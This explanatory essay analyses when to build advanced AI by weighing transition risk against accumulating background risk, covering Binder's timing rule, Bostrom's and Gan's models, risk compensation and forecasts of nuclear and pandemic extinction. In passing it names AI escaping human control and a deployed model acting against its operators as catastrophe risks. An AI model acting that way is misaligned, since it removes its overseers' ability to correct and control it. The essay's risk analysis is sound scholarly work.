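# State risks and transition risks in deciding when to build advanced AI

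## State risk, transition risk and the decision about timing

Advanced AI is AI that can outperform people at nearly all intellectual work and so transform society. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Every choice about when to build it is risky, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Building it could cause a catastrophe, for example if the AI permanently escaped human control, but it might also remove most of the dangers people already face, such as nuclear war, pandemics and ordinary death. Waiting leaves everyone exposed to those dangers. About 170,000 people die every day, and humanity faces a continuing risk of destruction, which Bostrom expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear.

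The dispute continues in 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, called in a 2025 book for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, and others want a pause. Bostrom replied that, for people alive today, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The two sides disagree about how dangerous AI is, but much of the dispute is about what people would lose by waiting.

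Two terms help to separate those questions. A *state risk* is the risk of staying in a given condition, and it accumulates over time. A *transition risk* is the risk of moving to a new condition, and it need not grow if the move takes longer. Living in a house with bad wiring carries a state risk, since each night adds a little to the chance of a fire. Rewiring the house carries a transition risk, because the electrician may get a shock, and working twice as fast does not halve that chance.

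The distinction seems to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls a transition risk a "step risk", according to *State vs. step risk*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The philosopher Toby Ord took up the distinction in *The Precipice* (2020). An earlier version of the entry cites a 2013 piece by Nick Beckstead as a forerunner.

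A state risk always gives some reason to leave the dangerous condition sooner, but a transition risk gives no general reason to go slowly. According to the EA Forum entry, there is no presumption for or against postponing or prolonging a transition. Ten years of delay would leave the transition just as dangerous if nobody used the time to prepare. Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about *The Precipice*, suggested that humanity should meet state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible. His suggestion is roughly right about state risks, but it overstates the case for going slowly with transition risks.

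### How a small risk accumulates

The risks that matter most to the timing question are those of *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's book, which defines existential risk as a threat to "humanity's longterm potential". Ord gave Fitch two examples that don't involve extinction. In one, a disaster ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever. In the other, which he calls a world in chains, a global totalitarian regime takes power and nobody can ever remove it.

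In probability theory, these are *absorbing states*, which a system never leaves once it enters them. With ordinary misfortunes, good years make up for bad ones and people learn from what went wrong, but neither is possible after entering an absorbing state. Because one occurrence is enough, the relevant measure is the probability that it happens at all before a given date.

That chance can be calculated from the *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate added up over the years is the *cumulative risk*, H. The probability that the catastrophe has happened by the end of those years is 1 − e^(−H). This is a little less than H, because the catastrophe can happen in year fifty only if it did not happen in the first forty-nine.

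A small annual risk can make catastrophe more likely than not if it lasts long enough. For illustration, suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year. Over ten years, H is 0.01 and the probability of catastrophe is about 1%. Over a hundred years, H is 0.1 and the probability is 9.5%. Over a thousand years, H is 1 and the probability is 63%.

A transition with a 10% chance of catastrophe adds a one-off risk rather than an annual one. This risk is the same whether the transition comes now or in a century, unless something changes in the meantime, such as safety research improving or builders becoming more reckless. The table combines the two risks, assuming that the transition stays equally dangerous throughout and that the 0.1% hazard stops if it goes well.

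| Years of waiting before the transition | Chance of catastrophe while waiting | Chance of catastrophe in the transition | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 10% | 66.9% |

On these assumptions, waiting is a pure loss, though a small one at first. The case for delay therefore depends entirely on the 10% shrinking. In 2021, Binder proposed a simple timing rule that balances the rate at which it shrinks against the hazard of waiting.

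The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that the hazard stops afterwards. In Ord's example, quoted in *What is existential security*, a constant risk of 1% per century gives humanity another hundred centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has already survived. But if the risk falls by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is better than 90%. This is because the risks over all future centuries add up to a finite total, an H of about 0.1 (1% divided by the one-tenth rate of decline). That is about as much risk as one century at the 0.1% annual hazard above.

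A hazard rate that levels off can also be survivable for a very long time if it is tiny. In the same essay's example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. But no civilization can survive indefinitely if its hazard rate always stays above some fixed level greater than zero. The argument that a good transition to advanced AI would make humanity safe works only if the transition brings the hazard rate close to zero or makes it keep falling, since halving the rate would only give humanity more time.

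### Where real dangers fall

An asteroid strike is a pure state risk. Without any means of deflection, a large asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, and no human decision is needed for the exposure to begin.

Nuclear weapons are harder to classify because inventing them was a transition risk and their continued existence is a state risk. Ord told Fitch that the atomic bomb was the point at which the risks humanity poses to itself rose above the natural ones. Each further year with arsenals in place adds to the chance of a nuclear war. The hazard rate also varies. Ord says friction between great powers led to the nuclear escalation of the Cold War, which raised the risk substantially. He guesses that ruling out great-power war would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century.

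Getting through a transition doesn't necessarily end the danger, though the word may suggest it does. Humanity got through the invention of nuclear weapons, but its hazard rate was higher afterwards than before.

AI is both kinds of risk. The EA Forum entry gives it as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. That fits one picture of how AI might arrive, in which a single system quickly goes from manageable to overwhelmingly capable and the outcome depends on how well its makers prepared. The risk would be about the same whether the jump took minutes or days. Training a more capable model is a step in this sense, because its makers find out once whether the new abilities come with dangerous behaviour.

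Keeping a dangerous model in operation carries a state risk, because each day it runs is another day on which somebody might steal or misuse it, or on which it might act against its operators. This is *interim risk*, the state risk from AI systems that are powerful but have not yet brought about the transition. *Background risk* is the state risk that humanity faces from every other source while advanced AI is not yet built. A pause before dangerous systems exist exposes people to background risk alone, while a pause after they exist adds interim risk.

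Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive through a long series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch. He models a single launch because it makes the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the lesson to carry over, which it partly does. If the transition consists of ten successive models, each with a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6%, close to that of a single step with a 10% risk. Spreading the ten models over twenty years instead of two lowers the risk per year but not the total from the steps, unless the developers use the gaps to make the later models safer. However, a single launch has no gaps between models, while a gradual transition may spend years in them, exposed to interim risk throughout.

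These cases count against inferring that most existential risk must come from transitions rather than from staying put. The wiki entry comes close to recommending that inference. According to the entry, natural risks tend to be state risks and man-made risks tend to be step risks, and man-made risks make up much more of the total.

The inference is weak, because the source of a danger doesn't determine whether staying in the current state for another year adds to the risk. Ord's first two examples of risks that humanity created for itself are nuclear weapons and climate change, and both risks now build up with time. A natural hazard can also result from a transition. Settlers on another planet, for example, would face its natural dangers only because they went there.

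The conclusion might still be true. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten and the total from all sources at one in six. AI then makes up around three-fifths of the total. If all of the AI risk is transition risk, transitions account for most of the danger on Ord's numbers. If a large part of it is interim risk, they may not. The answer depends almost entirely on how AI risk is classified, and calling the risk "man-made" doesn't help classify it.

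### Roulette and surgery

Writers on AI often use analogies to argue about timing, and two of these analogies support opposite conclusions. One compares building AGI to playing Russian roulette; Bostrom cites Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) and Russell (2024) as examples. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

The revolver analogy assumes that the player can put the gun down and walk away unharmed, that surviving a pull wins him nothing he needed, and that the odds will be one in six next year, as they are today. In the terms above, AI is then a pure transition risk and the background hazard is zero. Waiting adds no risk, so there is no real problem of timing. Anyone who accepts the analogy should wait as long as there is any safety left to gain, and should never build AI if there is none.

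Ord's total of one in six covers all existential risks over the next hundred years, including AI, so it describes humanity continuing on its present course. The odds match those of Russian roulette, but humanity can't avoid the whole risk by refusing to play. Declining to build AI would remove one part of it and leave the rest.

Bostrom's patient has advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation he can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. Bypass surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death but, if it succeeds, gives him many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends, among other things, on how much risk he will tolerate, how heavily he discounts later years, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. This analogy fits the structure better because it includes a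 state risk, a transition risk and a reason the transition might become safer with time. But much of its force comes from the patient's short life expectancy. A patient with the same diagnosis and thirty good years ahead of him would have good reason to consider waiting for a better surgeon.

Both analogies also overstate how much we know about the risks. Anyone can work out the odds with a revolver, and a heart surgeon has a record of past patients. Ord told Fitch that measuring a one-in-a-hundred chance by experiment might take a thousand trials, and that we can't run such trials for existential risks. Estimates of these risks have to rest on reasoning from whatever evidence there is. The patient also consents to his own operation, while a few developers may make the decision about AI for everyone.

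State risk is high for an individual but could be far lower for humanity as a whole. Bostrom's life-year model, which compares expected lifespans with and without superintelligence, starts from an average of 40 remaining years, equivalent to a constant hazard of 2.5% a year. For humanity, at an illustrative hazard of 0.1% a year, the expected wait before catastrophe is a thousand years. A *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who already exist, so the individual's risk is the relevant one. An *impersonal view* also counts people whose existence depends on what is chosen now, so human extinction weighs far more than the deaths of those now alive, and the relevant state risk is humanity's. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis to future work.

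## When waiting another year lowers total risk

Waiting another year lowers total risk if it reduces transition risk by more than the background risk it adds. Binder's deliberately simple 2021 model reduces that comparison to a rule with only two rates. In the model, humanity can launch a superintelligent system at any time. If the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its makers intend, humanity achieves its full potential and the background risk ends. If it is misaligned, everyone dies. The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good outcome, so life before the launch counts for nothing by comparison, and the model leaves out fates worse than extinction.

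### The rule

Let δ be the background hazard per year and q(t) the chance that a launch at time t ends in catastrophe. Humanity is still there at time t with probability e^(−δt), and a launch at that point succeeds with probability 1 − q(t). The chance of coming through both dangers is

W(t) = e^(−δt) × (1 − q(t)).

Now suppose that safety research lowers q at a proportional rate λ, so that q falls by λq per year. This raises W. Meanwhile the background hazard removes a fraction δ of whatever chance of success remains, which lowers W. Differentiating W gives the difference between the two effects, scaled by the chance of having survived so far:

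dW/dt = e^(−δt) × [λq − δ(1 − q)].

The factor in front is always positive, so waiting helps as long as λq is greater than δ(1 − q). Setting the two equal and solving for q gives the risk at which to go ahead:

q* = δ / (δ + λ).

The initial risk doesn't appear in this formula. It affects only the length of the wait, which is ln(q(0)/q*)/λ years, or zero if the risk is already below q*. Someone who puts the current risk at 90% and someone who puts it at 10% should therefore launch at the same level of risk if they agree on δ and λ. If λ is 10% a year, the pessimist has to wait 22 years longer to reach it.

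A looser rule, from McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), is that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of all other existential risks, and tends to raise it otherwise. This is a reasonable guide when delay reliably reduces the transition risk, but it can mislead. In Binder's model, a 50% transition risk that nobody can reduce gives no reason to wait, however small the background risk. Conversely, a 2% transition risk is small beside the 9.5% background risk that accumulates over a century at 0.1% a year, but if the transition risk is shrinking by 10% a year, it is still worth waiting seven years.

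### What the rule recommends

Suppose q starts at 20% and λ is 10% a year. Launching immediately gives an 80% chance of survival. The table shows the chance of survival with the best length of wait, for three illustrative background hazards.

| Background hazard per year (δ) | Risk at which to go ahead (q*) | Years of waiting | Chance of coming through | Gain over launching at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
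| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 | 99.4% | 19.4 points |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 | 96.1% | 16.1 points |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8 | 84.0% | 4.0 points |

A hundredfold change in δ shortens the wait from half a century to eight years. It also reduces the benefit of waiting, from removing nearly all of the original 20% risk to removing a fifth of it.

In the middle row, most of the remaining danger comes from the wait. Thirty years at 0.1% a year add about 3%, and the launch itself adds only 1%. The rule compares the risk of waiting one more year with the reduction in launch risk that year would bring, so the risk from past years of waiting is not a reason to launch sooner.

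The chance of success also changes fairly little near the best date. With δ at 0.1%, waiting ten years raises it from 80% to 91.7%, a gain of almost twelve percentage points. It is 95.4% after twenty years, 96.1% after thirty and 95.7% after forty, so building a decade before or after the best date lowers it by less than one point.

### Why any gamble is eventually worth taking

If the background hazard is constant, the chance of surviving without ever launching shrinks towards zero. In Binder's model, humanity should therefore eventually launch the system, however dangerous it is, as long as it has some chance of success. If the risk is 99% and nobody can reduce it, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

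The same reasoning limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − q(0). Launching after t years succeeds with probability at most e^(−δt), even if waiting makes the transition perfectly safe. If q(0) is 20% and δ is 0.1% a year, the two probabilities are equal at about 223 years, so any longer delay is worse than launching today.

The conclusion about the 99% gamble depends heavily on the assumption that life before the launch has no value. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving falls to 1% only after about 4,600 years. Launching now would offer the same 1% chance while giving up the long time humanity could otherwise expect to survive first. Anyone who gives that time real value should refuse the gamble, at least for now.

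The result also depends on the background hazard never dying away and on a successful launch ending it. In Ord's example of a risk that falls by a tenth each century, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely without any transition. In that case, a launch with a fixed 20% risk would increase total risk at any date.

Uncertainty about the hazard also weakens the result, though less than a falling hazard does. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) studies the related problem of how much to discount a future reward that may be lost before it arrives. A known constant hazard gives exponential discounting. If the hazard is uncertain, one should weight the outcome under each possible rate by that rate's probability, as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains. For one spread of possible rates, the chance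 of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average rate.

That curve falls far more slowly than an exponential, because the worlds that last a long time are mostly those where the hazard was low all along. With an average hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 9%, compared with 0.005% if the hazard is known to be 0.1%. The curve still falls to zero eventually, so the limiting result holds here. It fails if there is some chance that the hazard is zero or fades fast enough. For example, a 5% chance that humanity would be permanently safe without AI is better than a launch with a 4% chance of success.

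### Where the rule strains

In Binder's model, the launch risk q keeps falling towards zero, but some of the risk may be impossible to remove. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress just after AGI-capable systems exist, then a slowdown over several years, and finally a long period of very slow fundamental research. Suppose that q starts at 20% and can't fall below 5%, and that only the part above 5% shrinks by 10% a year. With δ at 0.1%, the best wait is 28 years instead of 30, but the risk at launch is about 6% instead of 1%. In this case, the floor mainly raises the risk humanity takes rather than changing the launch date, and the rule sets no maximum acceptable risk.

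A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows λ. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard. The best wait also responds awkwardly to λ, as the table shows for an initial risk of 20% and a background hazard of 0.1%.

| Rate of safety progress per year (λ) | Years of waiting | Risk at launch |
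|---|---|---|
| 0.4% or less | 0 | 20% |
| 1% | 79 | 9.1% |
| 10% | 30 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 9 | 0.2% |

The optimal wait is longest when safety research progresses slowly, but if progress is slightly slower still, it is better not to wait. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his life-year model, where both very fast and very slow progress favour an earlier launch. Two people who are pessimistic about safety research may therefore disagree about whether to pause, even if their estimates of λ are close.

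Someone who doesn't know λ, the rate of progress, can still compare what waiting would gain or lose. Suppose λ is either 10% a year or zero, and humanity commits to the 30-year wait. If the background hazard δ is 0.1% a year, the wait gains 16 percentage points if research works and loses 2.4 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile if research has more than about a 13% chance of working. If δ is 1%, the best wait is eight years, which gains 4 points or loses 6, and the required chance rises to 60%. The case for waiting under uncertainty is therefore strong when the background hazard is low, but when the hazard is high, it depends on evidence that the time will be useful.

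Bostrom adds safety tests to his model so that the launch date can depend on their results instead of being fixed in advance. The chance of failing a test equals the system's true risk at the time, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut that risk by another 20%. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and to keep working after repeated failures. The tests can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if the people in charge are prepared to act on a bad result.

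The background hazard may also change. If it only rises, the rule still works, because once another year stops being worthwhile it never becomes worthwhile again. But the rule can fail when the hazard rises temporarily. Suppose a two-year international crisis raises δ from 0.1% to 1% when q is 8% and falling by 10% a year. Following the rule would mean launching during the crisis, with a 92% chance of success. Waiting out the crisis and then another 19 years gives 95.2%. Binder notes that the inequality describes only the effect of a slightly longer wait, and that a much longer one can still be better.

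Part of the hazard may come from AI itself. Gan generalises the comparison to a laboratory that is already building a series of increasingly capable models. A month's pause is worthwhile if the safety knowledge it adds, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the interim risk, which is the hazard of keeping the current model in operation. Interim risk replaces δ in the comparison.

Gan's numerical scenario covers 18 months of development, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. It uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they aren't estimates. At full speed the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A one-month pause at the start, with safety research keeping its usual share of computing power, cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.117. Later pauses help less because the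 models are more dangerous to keep running. From month 15.9 onwards a pause raises the risk, because running the current model for another month adds more hazard than the month's research would remove from the rest of development.

Those figures are based on the assumptions that a month's research protects later models as well as the current one, and that stronger models don't make safety research more productive. Unless both are true, a later pause can be better than an early one.

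### One actor's threshold and humanity's

For humanity, δ includes only existential catastrophes. A government also fears losing a war that humanity would survive, and a company fears bankruptcy. If success with AI would protect them from those dangers too, their δ is larger than humanity's, so, judged by their own interests, they should accept more risk.

Suppose a government faces a 1% chance per year of being destroyed, while humanity's hazard is 0.1%. With λ at 10%, humanity should launch when q falls to 1%, but the government would launch at 9%. If q starts at 20%, the government would launch after 8 years instead of 30, which would lower humanity's chance of survival from 96.1% to 90.2%. This can happen even if the government is neither reckless nor mistaken about the technology and agrees with everyone else about q and λ.

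The gap is wider still for a mortal individual. In Bostrom's life-year model, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), where m0 is today's annual death rate of 2.5%, m1 is the rate after a successful launch, about 0.07%, and r is the rate of safety progress. This is Binder's formula adjusted for the deaths that would continue after launch. If r is 10% a year, launching is best at a risk of about 19%, so a person starting from a 20% risk would want to launch within four months.

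Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could raise total risk if it lowers q enough that a self-interested actor would launch, but not enough that humanity should.

This happens only if something else would have stopped the government above during the delay. Otherwise, it would have launched at 9% after eight years anyway, and a technique that cuts q to 8% today leaves humanity slightly better off. But suppose in five years a treaty will force everyone to wait for humanity's threshold. Without the technique, q is still 12% when the treaty arrives, so the government hasn't launched, and humanity eventually gets its 96.1%. With the technique, the government launches now and humanity gets 92%.

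Actors can also respond to safer methods by building more dangerous systems, which is called risk compensation. In *Notes on Risk Compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell models a single laboratory that chooses how capable a system to deploy. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where C is capability and S is the amount of safety work. If everyone survives, the laboratory gets a benefit of C + k, where k measures how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. The laboratory does best by choosing C = S − k, or by deploying nothing if S is smaller than k.

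When k is 1 and the laboratory does one unit of safety work, it doesn't deploy and survival is certain. With two units, it deploys and the chance of survival falls to 61%. With ten units, the chance is 41%. More safety work makes any given system safer, but the laboratory responds by building a more capable system, which adds more risk than the safety work removes.

This extreme result holds only if the benefits of capability have no limit. When capability is already close to the most anyone would want, further safety work does make people safer. In Trammell's example, early improvements to aircraft led to more crashes because people began to fly, while later ones made each flight much less likely to crash.

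Safety work also backfires only if developers are holding back for safety's sake. One reader objected that they weren't. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought this had a good chance of changing once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. A similar condition applies in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between states, where compensation weakens or reverses safety gains when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies. But Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, found that worrying levels of compensation can occur without competition, though competition often makes them worse. As one remedy, Trammell suggests combining safety work with a legal cap on capability, so that developers can't use the extra safety to build something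 more dangerous.

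## How large the background risk is

Binder's rule requires a value for δ, the yearly chance that something other than advanced AI destroys humanity. In the examples above, the best wait fell from 53 years to eight as δ rose from 0.01% to 1%. The true value is hard to estimate because nobody has observed a human extinction. Every estimate is either an inference from how long humans have survived or the judgment of someone who has studied the question.

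The risks of catastrophe and extinction need separate figures. Forecasters often define a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. In the forecasts below, nuclear war is 15 to 54 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to cause extinction, so using one figure for the other would be a serious error. Ord's figures differ from both because they also include permanent disasters that leave survivors.

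### Natural hazards

Natural hazards are the least important part of the background risk, but the evidence about them is the best. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) infers a limit on the extinction rate from how long humans have survived, since a high rate would have made such long survival very unlikely. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. At an extinction rate of one in 870,000 a year, it would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is probably lower.

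The bound depends on whose survival record one uses and how much confidence one wants. With the same 10% standard, the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* alone give a bound of one in 87,000 per year. If the standard is a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, the bound is one in 14,000 per year, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard it as nearly certain that the risk is lower than that.

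Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of survivorship bias and found that it usually has little effect on the bounds. The bias arises because a species needs time to develop science, so any species that can do this calculation has already survived that long, however dangerous its world was. But if extinction typically came within a thousand years, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early and would look back on a short history. When science arrives by a single chance step, correcting for the bias loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two. The argument fails only if science practically had to take about 200,000 years. They think that is implausible, partly because some communities in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

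The figure of one in 870,000 is still less solid than the others. It is based on the survival of a genus rather than a single species, and several species of *Homo* died out during that time. One estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is slightly higher. But the known hazards are rarer. Asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once every six million years, and the vast lava eruptions linked to mass extinctions occur every 20 to 30 million years.

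Modern conditions could make natural events more dangerous. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, for example, and air travel spreads disease. Seth Baum raises this objection to the bound, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note in their review of the field, *Extinction of the human species* (2025). But given the bound, modern life would have to have made natural disease at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times on the stricter bound, for it to carry a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction each year. Natural hazards therefore add about 0.0001% a year, or 0.01% a century, which is also Ord's figure. Nearly all of the background risk must come from things people have made or will make.

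### Nuclear war

The same survival arithmetic gives a much weaker result for nuclear war, because the record is only about eighty years long. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were a constant 2.9%, there would be a 10% chance of getting through eighty years without one, so rates much above that are unlikely. But the chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years is 45% at a yearly risk of 1%, and 92% at 0.1%. The record is only about twice as likely at the lower rate, so it is weak evidence for choosing between two rates that differ tenfold. Conditions also changed over the period. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and has about 12,500 now, while important arms-control treaties have lapsed.

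Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also help in estimating the risk. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take his lower figure and assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. This gives an extinction risk of about one in 3,000 for 1962, more than four times their most cautious bound on the yearly risk from all natural causes.

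Some forecasters have estimated the risk of war by multiplying the number of near misses by the chance that each would have become a war. The result depends almost entirely on that chance. Suppose there were ten near misses over 80 years. If each had a 10% chance of ending in war, the average risk was about 1.25% a year, and there was a 35% chance that none would lead to war. If each had a 1% chance, the average was 0.125% a year, and the chance of avoiding war was 90%. The record is compatible with both. A false alarm that somebody caught is evidence that false alarms happen, but also that people catch them. Some incidents may also still be secret, which would make the count too low.

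The remaining evidence is expert judgment. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records at predicting shorter-term events) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median specialist put the probability at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. A sample of the American public said 10%.

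Earlier surveys gave much higher probabilities, but they asked about events far less severe than extinction. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. A single bomb would have counted as an attack. None occurred, though one decade without an attack doesn't refute a 20% forecast.

The main source for the risk of extinction itself is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported in 2023. Over several months, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts exchanged arguments in teams and revised their forecasts. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that the median nuclear expert gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.55% chance that they cause extinction by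 then. The superforecasters' medians were 4% and 0.074%.

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of two for catastrophe and by a factor of more than seven for extinction, so most of their disagreement is about how bad a large nuclear war would be. The main way such a war could kill nearly everyone is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. Climate modellers disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team that estimates more than five billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, and another that predicts much less soot. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with anything else.

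Individual estimates vary widely around these medians. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

The hazard also depends on what governments do. The specialists whom Williams and colleagues surveyed thought that six practical policies, including a crisis communications network linking national leaders, would together halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median participant thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple it. A government that wanted to wait a decade for AI could therefore lower the nuclear risk of waiting.

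### Pandemics

Past pandemics provide a base rate for estimating the risk of another bad one. Bridget Williams reports that most teams in the tournament put the historical chance of a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.1% to 0.5% a year, most often around 0.3%. If a rate of around 0.3% continued, the chance of such a pandemic by 2100 would be 20% to 24%. The forecasters gave lower estimates because vaccines, antibiotics and surveillance have improved.

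That frequency is of little use for estimating the risk of extinction. The 1918 influenza, one of the worst pandemics on record, killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people. European diseases killed about 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas, but those people had no previous exposure to them, and few populations are now so isolated. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone.

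The risk from engineered pathogens is harder to estimate because there are so few past attacks to go on. The tournament's forecasters found one instance in the twentieth century of a state killing at least a thousand people with biological weapons, Japan's attacks on China, and no suspected instance by a non-state group. They agreed that the technology was getting easier to use but disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus both lethal and contagious enough. Many also doubted that anyone would want a weapon that can't be aimed.

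Recent studies estimate the yearly hazard more directly, but for much smaller events. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists for the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median baseline was 0.3% a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* includes a model with a baseline of 0.1% a year for an epidemic started by a lone attacker. A death toll of 100,000 is about one person in 80,000 worldwide, so neither figure can be used as an estimate of the extinction hazard.

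For extinction, the estimates are very far apart. The table sets the tournament's medians, which Hadshar and Williams collected, beside Ord's estimates.

| Source of risk | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Experts in each field, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 0.012% | 1.01% | 3.3% |
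| Other natural hazards | 0.0043% | not listed | 0.01% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| All causes | 1% | not listed | 16.7% |

Ord's figure for pathogens is about 275 times the superforecasters'. His broader definition explains some of that gap, but surely not most of it. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is too high, and Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the chance of full extinction from a biological weapon extremely low but didn't rule it out. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters' and below the nuclear experts'. Someone who accepts Ord's high background risk is therefore relying mainly on his view of biotechnology and of technologies that don't yet exist.

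### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about nearly every danger. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views over months of debate, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

Forecasters disagreed partly because they started from different historical base rates. For nuclear war, most took the historical frequency of catastrophe to be zero, because even Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than a tenth of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that this choice alone could change the estimate tenfold or more. Those with higher forecasts also tended to give more weight to Cold War near misses and to the mistakes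 leaders made before them.

Selection probably matters as well, because the institute recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to work there. Its general experts on existential risk gave nuclear extinction a 0.7% chance, slightly more than the nuclear specialists did, so detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons can't be the whole explanation. The pathogen figure of 1.01% comes from only seven people. The superforecasters' estimates also have a weakness, because superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have often discussed forecasts with one another.

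Forecasting accuracy has not so far shown whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Experts and superforecasters scored almost the same on them. Forecasters who did well on those questions were about as worried about existential risk as those who did badly. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change.

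A rule of always predicting no catastrophe does well in most years but would miss every catastrophe. Checking whether a yearly risk is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 would take many thousands of comparable years, and no forecaster has a record nearly that long. The expert and superforecaster figures both deserve some weight, but averaging them would still leave the size of the risk uncertain.

### From a century's total to the cost of a year

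People who argue for hastening AI sometimes take a total risk such as Ord's one in six, work out the constant yearly hazard that would produce it over a century (about 0.18%), and treat that as the risk added by each year of delay. This calculation contains three mistakes, which can overstate the added risk of a short delay by a factor of ten or more.

The most obvious problem with using Ord's total risk of 16.7% as the background risk δ is that it includes the 10% risk from AI. Binder's rule already counts the danger from AI in q, the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe. Counting it again in δ has the absurd effect that the more dangerous AI is, the riskier waiting appears and the sooner one should launch. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all the others is 5/6 divided by 9/10, or 92.6%, so the background risk is 7.4% over the century, an average of 0.08% a year.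 This is slightly more than 16.7% minus 10% because a world that avoids an AI catastrophe is still exposed to the other risks.

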